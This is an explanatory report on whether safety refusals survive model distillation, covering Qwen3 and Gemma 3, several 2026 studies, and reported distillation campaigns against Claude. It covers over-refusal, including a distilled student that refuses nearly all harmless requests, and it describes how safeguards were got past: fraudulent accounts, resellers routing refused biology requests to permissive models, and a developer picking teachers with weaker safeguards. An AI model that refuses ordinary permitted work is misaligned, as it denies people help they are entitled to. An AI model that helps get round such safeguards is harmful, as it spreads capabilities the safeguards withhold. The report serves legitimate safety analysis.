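They still needed harmful prompts, and someone had to label them. ThinkSafe uses SafeChain's labels, so the student learns SafeChain's distinction between harmful and harmless prompts instead of a teacher's. For a dual-use question about malware, a careful teacher might explain how to detect it but not how to build it. ThinkSafe instructs the student only to refuse prompts labelled harmful. For prompts labelled harmless, it keeps the student's usual answer if that answer passes the filter.

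## Qwen3, Gemma 3 and other models distilled by their own developers

DeepSeek had thousands of harmful prompts but, as far as its description shows, did not use them to train its student models. Other companies that distil their own models can include such prompts. They keep prompts written to test their safety policies, along with jailbreaks that testers have found. They can give these to the teacher as often as they like, without a moderation filter blocking its answers, and can read the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word.

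Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 are two well-known model families made partly by distillation. Their technical reports explain the method but do not state whether the prompts included harmful requests, so the reports don't show that the small models learned how each company's large model handles harm.

### What outsiders have instead

Anyone outside the company has to rely on public prompts. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open datasets on language model safety released by December 2024. Of these, 112 were intended only for testing models. Only six consist of good example conversations made for training, including the dataset by Bianchi and colleagues.

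An outsider can still send test prompts to a teacher and record the answers, as Zhang and colleagues did with XSafety, but those prompts are then no longer a fair test of the student. The public prompts are also fairly narrow. Of the 144 datasets, 113 are only in English. About half are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few come from people using a model naturally. A company's own records probably help most with other languages and real users' phrasing.

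Outsiders are at less of a disadvantage when the teacher's weights are public. Anyone can download Qwen3 or Gemma 3, run it without a provider's filter and read its word probabilities. Most of what researchers know about distilling refusals in this way comes from such models, not from the companies' own reports.

### The small Qwen3 models

Alibaba trained its flagship Qwen3 models in four stages after pretraining. The first was supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions in maths, code, logic and science. The second was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third trained the models to answer both with and without written reasoning, and the fourth used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

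*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the aims of the fourth stage as following instructions, keeping to formats, matching people's preferences, using tools and handling specialised tasks such as answering from retrieved documents. Refusing harmful requests is not on the list. The model could still have learned to refuse them in the preference stage, which used a reward model trained on human judgements, since people may have preferred refusals to dangerous answers.

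Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped the four stages and learned from the larger ones in two phases:

1. The teachers answered prompts with and without reasoning, and the student trained on the written answers.
2. The student answered prompts itself. Training then moved its next-word probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in the family.

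This took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process and gave better scores. The report says nothing about how prompts were chosen in the second phase except that "prompts are sampled". *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the report also does not specify whether the student matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible word or only for some of them.

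The report's "alignment" tests measure instruction-following, writing and how highly a judge rates the answers. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a later family of models that also handle images, describes the same two phases and is just as brief about the prompts.

In outside tests of the Qwen3 models, before Lee and colleagues repaired them, the share of StrongREJECT requests answered harmfully ranged from 66.5% for the 0.6B model to 8.3% for the 4B model. Alibaba describes a single distillation procedure for all these sizes. If the prompts were the same too, a gap in them cannot explain why the smallest model answered harmfully eight times as often as the 4B model. The larger model may have learned more from the same examples, or pretraining may have already made it better at recognizing what is harmful.

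Size seems to affect safety less among the larger models. On MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 5.7% for the 8B model and 6.9% for the 14B model. Developers should therefore be least willing to infer a student's safety from its teacher's when the student is among the smallest.

### Gemma 3

According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google distilled all four Gemma 3 models from a teacher model, both during and after pretraining. The models have 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

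In pretraining, the student is trained on ordinary text to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. To save space, Google sampled 256 candidate words at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It set the probabilities of all other words to zero and rescaled the sampled ones to add up to 1. If the sample contained only two words, with teacher probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, their targets would become 0.67 and 0.33. The text takes the place of prompts, and Google had filtered it to reduce unsafe content.

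The second distillation turned the base model into an assistant. The teacher was a large instruct model that the report does not name. Google also used reinforcement learning, with rewards for helpfulness, maths, coding and other abilities, and aimed to make the model less harmful.

Google removed examples with unsafe or toxic model outputs from Gemma 3's training data. Because this filter checks the answer, it would keep a polite refusal of a harmful request, unlike filters that drop every conversation with a flagged prompt. Google also reports adding examples that encourage refusals, but these were meant to stop the model from making up facts, so they probably taught it to admit ignorance more than to turn down dangerous requests.

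To test the finished models, Google ran many synthetic adversarial queries and had people label the answers. It calls the rate of policy violations low but gives no figures, either overall or by model size. It justifies a shorter set of tests partly by arguing that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". That argument is sensible for dangerous knowledge, because a small model usually knows less chemistry than a large one, but a large model's results are a poor guide to whether a small one will refuse, as the small Qwen3 models show.

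### Training on harmful and harmless requests together

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) studies distillation with prompts that do include harmful requests. It uses WildJailbreak, a dataset with four types of prompt: direct harmful requests, direct harmless requests, harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. One of the harmless prompts asks for the most effective way to exterminate computer viruses. A student trained on such prompts can learn when not to refuse, which it could not learn from the safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues.

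The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers drew 1,500 prompts of each type and dropped the longest, which left 5,967. To each prompt they added a sentence telling the model to refuse if it considered the request unsafe.
2. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote an answer to each prompt in a batch of 64.
3. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, read the prompt and the student's answer. At every position it gave its own probabilities for the next word.
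4. Training adjusted the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at those positions.
5. The student answered the next batch with its new weights. After 376 rounds it had gone through the prompts four times.

Unlike written answers, the teacher's probabilities can correct the student's own mistakes. If the student has begun to explain how to commit a burglary, those probabilities can favour words that break off the explanation. A dataset of the teacher's answers would contain no examples of stopping partway through if the teacher always refused in its first sentence.

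Before training, the student refused more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones than the teacher did. Training moved both refusal rates towards the teacher's. The trends were the same on prompts the student had not trained on. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, judged which answers were refusals.

Alibaba had already trained both models by distillation. The 1.7B model could evidently learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones better than Alibaba had taught it to, so its size cannot fully explain its earlier mistakes. A shortage of such prompts in Alibaba's distillation data would explain them. But the added sentence may have confused the small model more than the large one, in which case the training may partly have taught it to follow that one instruction.

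Results for Gemma 3 make this second possibility hard to dismiss. With the sentence written for Qwen, the 4B model refused 10% of the harmless requests and the 27B model refused 32%. With a slightly different wording, the 4B model refused 19.5% and the 27B model 12%. Which model looks more cautious depends on the instruction's wording, so one comparison between a small and a large model provides little evidence about what distillation passed on. Strauss and colleagues used the second wording to train the 4B model with the 27B model as its teacher. Again, the student came to refuse fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones.

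### How the same prompts produced a student that refuses almost everything

The method above compares the two models one word at a time. Strauss and colleagues also tried a sequence-level version with the same prompts and teacher, which rewards the student for whole answers to which the teacher assigns a high probability. This student refused nearly all of the harmless requests and nearly all of the harmful ones, although the teacher refused only 17.5% of the harmless requests.

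The cause is a preference for openings after which the two models agree. Refusals are short and much alike, so once an answer has begun as a refusal, student and teacher have little left to disagree about. A helpful answer can continue in countless ways. Strauss and colleagues prove that sequence-level training in effect replaces the teacher's probability for a word with a target proportional to:

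teacher's probability · e^(−divergence of the two models' continuations after that word)

Suppose the first word alone decides whether an answer helps or refuses. For a harmless request, the teacher gives the helping word a probability of 0.825 and the refusing word 0.175, and the continuations diverge by 5 after the helping word and by 0.5 after the refusing one. Multiplying each probability by e^(−divergence) gives 0.825 · e^(−5), or about 0.0056, for the helping word and 0.175 · e^(−0.5), or about 0.106, for the refusing word. Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the refusing word a target of 95%.

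The target shifts back as the student learns to continue helpful answers the way the teacher does, but this can take an extremely long time. For a simplified task with L choices in a row, the researchers prove that the sequence-level version needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with L². The word-by-word version needs at most about L · ln L steps.

The sequence-level student refused nearly all harmless requests even when it wrote out its reasoning, although its teacher refused only 7.5% of them when it could reason first. When asked about exterminating computer viruses, the student reasoned that the question was safe and then wrote "I refuse to answer." Its training set had thousands of harmless prompts, and the teacher answered most of them, so nothing was missing from the prompt mix.

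Even word-by-word training involves a choice that could affect refusals. The forward version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages over the teacher's words, and the reverse version averages over the student's. When the student is at a given point in its answer, the two versions push up the score of a word in proportion to:

- forward: teacher's probability − student's probability
- reverse: student's probability · [ln(teacher's probability / student's probability) + reverse divergence at that point]

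Suppose that, on a harmful request, the teacher gives the refusing word a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, and both put the rest on a single helping word. The push toward refusing is 0.899 with forward KL divergence but 0.001 · (6.8 + 2.3), or about 0.009, with reverse KL divergence, which is about a hundred times weaker. A student that hardly ever refuses could therefore learn refusals very slowly with reverse KL divergence, even if its data contained plenty of harmful prompts.

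Strauss and colleagues confirmed the effect with programming functions the student had never seen, not with refusals. On WildJailbreak both versions worked, probably because Qwen3-1.7B already refused fairly often. The Qwen3 report says Alibaba minimised the divergence, but not in which direction.

### SafeSteer: a teacher that refuses harmless requests too

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a teacher by altering an instruct model. They measured how the model's internal state differs between harmful and harmless requests, using 160 of each, and added that difference to its state at every word. The altered model refused almost everything, so no developer would want to copy it in full. Asked who Larry Page is, one version replied that it could not give guidance on illegal activities.

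The student, which was the unaltered model, wrote eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, and the teacher scored them. The loss covered only the 50 words and word fragments that the added signal most often made more likely, including "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful".

The table shows each model's average attack success rate over seven sets of harmful prompts, and the share of 805 ordinary, harmless instructions it refused.

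| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused by teacher | Harmless refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 98.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 96.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 100% | 1.2% |

The two Qwen models became about three times as safe on average, while the Llama models improved much less. Each model's average over five tests of knowledge, maths, code and instruction-following changed by no more than a point, although individual scores changed by up to 2.4 points. All four models already had safety training, which the method requires because it amplifies an existing refusal signal.

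The students did not pick up the teacher's tendency to refuse harmless requests. All 100 training prompts were harmful, so the training data did not show how the teacher responded to harmless ones. Here the harmless prompts were missing rather than the harmful ones, but the result fits the same claim that students do not learn behaviour the prompts never elicit. However, training was also very short and the loss ignored nearly the whole vocabulary, and either could have kept the teacher's influence small.

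Refusals of harmless instructions also rose, from about 18 to 32 of the 805 for Qwen3-4B, and doubled for Qwen2.5-7B. The test instructions were everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, and few resembled harmful ones. A student trained only on harmful prompts might do worse on XSTest, as the students of Bianchi and colleagues did.

In one failed variant, Li and colleagues picked the 50 words from answers written by the unaltered Llama-3-8B instead of the teacher. The list filled up with line breaks and other formatting. Training on it raised the model's attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%, because the model learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing.

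A comparison method used preference optimisation on a mixture with a much larger share of ordinary data, half safety and half helpfulness. It raised the average attack success rate from 3.8% to 15.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 4.6% to 8.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it for the other two models. Training with a different method on 100 harmful prompts had made Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B safer. The share of harmful prompts is therefore a poor predictor of safety unless the training method is the same.

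Developers can use a similar method against jailbreaks. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the student a disguised harmful request, while a copy of the same model sees the plain request and acts as the teacher. It also adds harmless prompts to keep other behaviour stable. Attacks succeeded less often than they did against earlier defences, but the model still refused some harmless requests.

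### Safety training after distillation

A small model may have learned to refuse without distillation, because its developer can train refusals separately. Google says it used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to steer Gemma 3 away from harmful answers. Gemma 3 could have learned to refuse this way even if its distillation prompts contained no harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues measured a low attack success rate of 4.8% for the 12B model on MultiJail, which either distillation or the separate training could explain.

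Google could find out how much of a small Gemma model's tendency to refuse comes from distillation by measuring the safety score of a version that had been distilled but had not gone through the safety training. If that version refused about as often as the finished one, most of the tendency came from distillation. Outsiders cannot run this test on the released models.

Separate safety training is a less convincing explanation for the small Qwen3 models' refusals, because Alibaba presents distillation as a replacement for the four-stage process and describes no later safety stage for these models. The refusals could come from pretraining, from harmful prompts that the report does not mention, or from the teacher's probabilities on harmless prompts. The last is possible in principle, since Mansurov and colleagues found some transfer of that kind in their password experiment, but it was weak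 for most triggers. DeepSeek-R1's students, which also had no safety stage after distillation, often answered harmful requests.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the two kinds of training combine. The teacher model was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had turned unsafe web pages into safer text, refusal dialogues and educational articles before pretraining. The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, the ordinary model of the same size.

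The student wrote continuations to prompts from SafeLM's safety material, and the teacher scored each next word. Every model in the comparison, including the teacher, then received the same safety training on general conversations, harmful requests and jailbreaks. With that training alone, the ordinary SmolLM2 reached what Shang and colleagues call satisfactory safety. Separate safety training can therefore make a small model refuse harmful requests without a safe teacher.

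The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further on GSM8K's school maths problems. The average attack success rate rose by 11.58 percentage points for the model that had only the safety training, and by 5.00 points for the one that had also learned from SafeLM. A safety test at release could miss this difference, which would affect people who download a small model and adapt it to their own work.

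The student averaged 48.2% on tests of knowledge, common sense and maths, compared with 27.4% for the teacher, so it did not inherit the teacher's weaknesses in these areas. Shang and colleagues report that the extra durability depended on both a teacher with safe pretraining and answers written by the student itself. Students that trained on the teacher's answers, or learned from a teacher with only ordinary safety training, did not get the same benefit.

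All of these students saw plenty of text about harmful subjects during distillation, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have gained the same durability from SafeLM through ordinary prompts. Distilling another student from SafeLM on harmless text, then giving it the same safety training, would test this.

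## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Alibaba and several other Chinese developers of training on the answers of American models. Outsiders can reach those models only through the provider's filters, whereas Alibaba faces no outside filter when it distils its own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that models trained this way lack the safeguards of the models they imitate. The accusers have published much more about the number of prompts these developers sent than about their content.

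### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made the first detailed accusations in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the three companies got access through resellers. It traced the traffic to them "with high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own platforms.

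Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions. Google described similar activity without naming anyone, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made the charge official in a memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign of this kind, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026).

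In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven companies. The table combines its counts with those from February.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million, May to July | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | reasoning, coding, tool use, operating a computer |
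| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |
| Zhipu | none reported | 3.4 million in 17 days | reasoning, data cleaning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | none reported | 400,000 in 20 days | answers to its own users' conversations |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | coding, tool use |
| SenseTime | none reported | no count | transcripts bought from resellers |

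The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu (Z.ai) used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning the company had already collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as data processing like this and calls it rather benign.

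The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and a sixth company, StepFun. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

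Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with other evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released after that period, in August and September 2025, and long after R1's release in January. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is one Zhipu abandoned.

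DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. China's embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The accusers have something to gain. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. In February, it argued that people who take Chinese progress as proof that the limits have failed don't see how much of that progress comes from American models. The agencies describe the campaigns as a threat to American technological leadership. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that distillation is common in the industry and that American AI companies face lawsuits over their own training data. The accusers may also have a weak legal case, since LawAI finds it hard to argue that answers available to any account holder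 are trade secrets.

These interests are a good reason to be careful with words like "attack" and claims about harm, but a weaker reason to doubt the traffic counts. Anthropic can take those counts from its own logs, though outsiders can't check them.

### What the companies asked

Most of the reported prompts were about work. Anthropic gives an approximate example in which the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Such a prompt looks ordinary on its own, but not when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. The agencies also list maths, legal tasks, customer service and creative writing. None of these descriptions includes a company sending harmful requests to learn how Claude refuses them.

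There is so much data that it would still be rash to assume it contains no harmful requests. Alpaca had one of the lowest shares of harmful prompts, at about 0.01%. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would include about 15,000, many times the few hundred with which Bianchi and colleagues made LLaMA safer. The true number could be much lower, since a coding agent sends many similar messages during one task. Alibaba may also have discarded refusals. No experiment has tested how a few thousand refusals among 150 million other answers affect a model.

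DeepSeek did ask for one kind of restraint, having Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek understood that a student model learns to avoid a subject from examples of avoiding it, and collected such examples for the subjects it wanted avoided.

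Before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, its researchers used public lists of software flaws to write capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program. According to Anthropic, they had another American developer's best model solve the challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had tried Fable first but gave up because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered, and they chose the other two models specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

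Zhipu did sample dual-use prompts, but to improve its model's abilities. A refusal doesn't solve a challenge, so anyone collecting solutions has reason to discard refusals and to choose a teacher that refuses less often. A student trained on the remaining answers gets many examples of dual-use prompts, nearly all answered with full help.

Other companies took prompts from their own users. Anthropic reports that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its own Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own models and then replayed their conversations to Claude. The evidence for all three cases comes from Anthropic's records and investigation.

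Moonshot's 300,000 requests would contain about 480 harmful prompts at ShareGPT's flagged rate of 0.16%, and about 18,000 at WildChat's rate of 6.05%. Coding sessions, which made up much of DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's traffic, probably contain fewer harmful prompts.

At least a few of the relayed requests were plainly sensitive. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to China's army, uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras and asked whether the person being tracked was behaving abnormally. A DeepSeek user was building a police system that compares people's movements with police records. Anthropic doesn't report how Claude replied to the Kimi user. If Claude helped, a model trained on the exchange would learn to help with surveillance.

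### What comes back for a harmful prompt

An outsider collecting a model's responses may get a written refusal to a harmful prompt, or only a notice that a classifier has blocked the request. Programs that send Claude Fable 5 a flagged request receive a reason for the refusal, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). The collector can learn from such a notice that a filter acted, but not how the model would have handled the request.

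The outsider can also lose the account after repeated violations, and then can't collect harmless answers either. So even a collector who wanted refusals would have a reason to send few harmful prompts.

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. A collector who ignores the notice would record Opus's answer as Fable's, and that answer might be a refusal or less expert help.

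At first, Fable 5 also limited its help with developing advanced language models without telling the user, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* criticises. Anthropic apologised and made the switch to Opus visible there too. In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI similarly advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is worth less. A collector can therefore no longer be sure that a recorded answer is what an ordinary customer would get.

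Resellers can make the records even less reliable. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists that sent biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. It also reports that resellers often save their customers' conversations and that some sell them. It doesn't accuse this platform of selling conversations, but transcripts from such a service would pair requests Claude would refuse with answers from more permissive models.

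Outsiders get help with many dual-use questions. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known, potentially catastrophic weapons, so it largely let through two projects on new toxins that had mostly medical aims. The company concludes that no classifier can reliably judge intent in such technical work and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biology abilities. A student model cannot learn this vetting from any mix of prompts, because the company decides who may ask before the model answers.

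### Two claims about lost safeguards

In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain those safeguards". By September, it was writing without qualification that the safeguards "do not transfer". Both are claims about what happens to a student model during imitation.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) makes a different claim, that companies have released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards". Whether this is true depends on what each developer did before release. A student model could lose all its refusals during imitation and learn new ones in later safety training. It could also keep its teacher's refusals and still be unsafe to release, if the teacher had relied on filters outside the model.

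Anthropic has published no experiment that tests the claim about mechanism. It does report, without giving figures, that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biology or cybersecurity work even when the training exchanges contain little on either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. If refusals transfer less broadly than reasoning does, prompts about code and maths would be enough to produce a capable student that seldom refuses. The small models distilled from R1 fit that description, though most started from base models that had no safety training to lose.

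The February claim is true of classifiers and identity checks whatever the prompts were, because these safeguards are not part of the model that writes the answers. It may not hold for refusals that a developer trains into the model itself. In experiments with other teacher models, some students gained refusals and others lost them, depending on the answers they were trained on and the model they started from.

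### Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran the most detailed test of a model from one of the accused companies, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download in June 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so any filter on Z.ai's online service could not affect the results.

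GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with openly malicious hacking. It resisted even the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. However, it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve many steps to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code engine into a working attack. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models CAISI tested but less often than the other Chinese ones.

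GLM-5.2 can clearly refuse requests, so February's warning that dangerous abilities can spread with many protections "stripped out entirely" doesn't describe it well. It might have learned to refuse from American models' answers, from Z.ai's own safety training or from pretraining, but CAISI's tests can't show which. The contrast between the two cybersecurity results suggests that the model reacts to stated bad intentions, which the ExploitBench tasks don't contain.

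Another part of the report suggests that the ten tasks are not evidence of a safeguard lost in copying. To measure ability, CAISI ran American models with their outer filters off but their trained refusals still in place.

| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% |

The American models evidently developed exploits too. A perfect copy of any of them would also develop exploits when asked, even if its training data contained every refusal the original model produced. If the public versions refuse these requests, the main reason is probably the filters outside the model.

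The biology comparison has a similar limit, because the American models had their classifiers switched on and GLM-5.2 had only its own refusals. The comparison is fair for what the public can get from each model, the subject of the October claim, but it can't show what imitation removed.

It is also unclear how much GLM-5.2 learned from American models. It came out on 16 June, and Anthropic's counts for Zhipu cover June and July, so at least some of that traffic came too late to be used in training it. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year, but some of those tokens may have been for later models.

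CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model helped without pushback and did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. The headline suggests that distillation may explain this gap. If Moonshot did train on Fable 5's answers, the filters on Fable could have kept its best hacking work out of the data. They would also have kept out any refusals Fable might have written, because Opus would have answered instead.

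These tests give good support to the October claim. Both companies released models that help develop working attacks, and people who download the weights can remove any remaining refusals. But "proportionally" is not a clear standard, and Z.ai took more care with its next model. It delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and chose temporary guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

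GLM-5.3 had become much better at hacking. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for the model, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In an explanation quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says it took the base model behind GLM-5.2 and greatly extended the later training. Imitation data and safety training would both normally enter at that stage, but Z.ai doesn't say in that explanation how much either contributed.

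A proper test of the February claim would compare a model just before and just after it trained on American models' answers, with no safety training in between, but only the developers have those versions.

### What Anthropic's new defences change

In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports more exactly that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The figure covers Claude's written reasoning, so the number of prompts and final answers may have fallen less.

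In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 许 explains that distillers want a model's reasoning most. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

One defence, called preserved thinking, restricts how customers' programs can alter a conversation that already contains reasoning. According to Anthropic, it covers every account that uses the API on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August on older models. The company also uses classifiers to block attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

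These measures depend mainly on who is asking and whether they want the reasoning, so they should reduce harmful and harmless prompts by about the same proportion. The mix would stay the same, but the dataset would cover fewer harmful prompts. Suppose a collector expected a million answers with full reasoning, including 1,600 (0.16%) to harmful prompts. A 90% cut would leave 160 of those, which might still teach a student model to refuse direct requests, but a 99% cut would leave 16, which probably wouldn't.

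Anyone with a working account can still see Claude's refusals, but the reasoning behind them becomes harder to get. Such reasoning may have made Pathmanathan and Huang's student models more resistant to jailbreaks. By hiding Claude's reasoning, Anthropic may protect Claude's abilities and also make its judgement about harmful requests harder to copy.

Pricing could slightly reduce the share of harmful prompts in these datasets. 许 reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Where this applies to harmful requests, a collector pays for the prompt and gets nothing to train on, which is one more reason to leave such prompts out.

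The biggest change may come from collectors who switch to a different teacher model. Anthropic warns that distillers will turn to less protected models unless other developers adopt similar defences, and Zhipu had already switched to one for its cybersecurity challenges. The student is then trained on the same prompts, answered by whichever teacher refuses the fewest.
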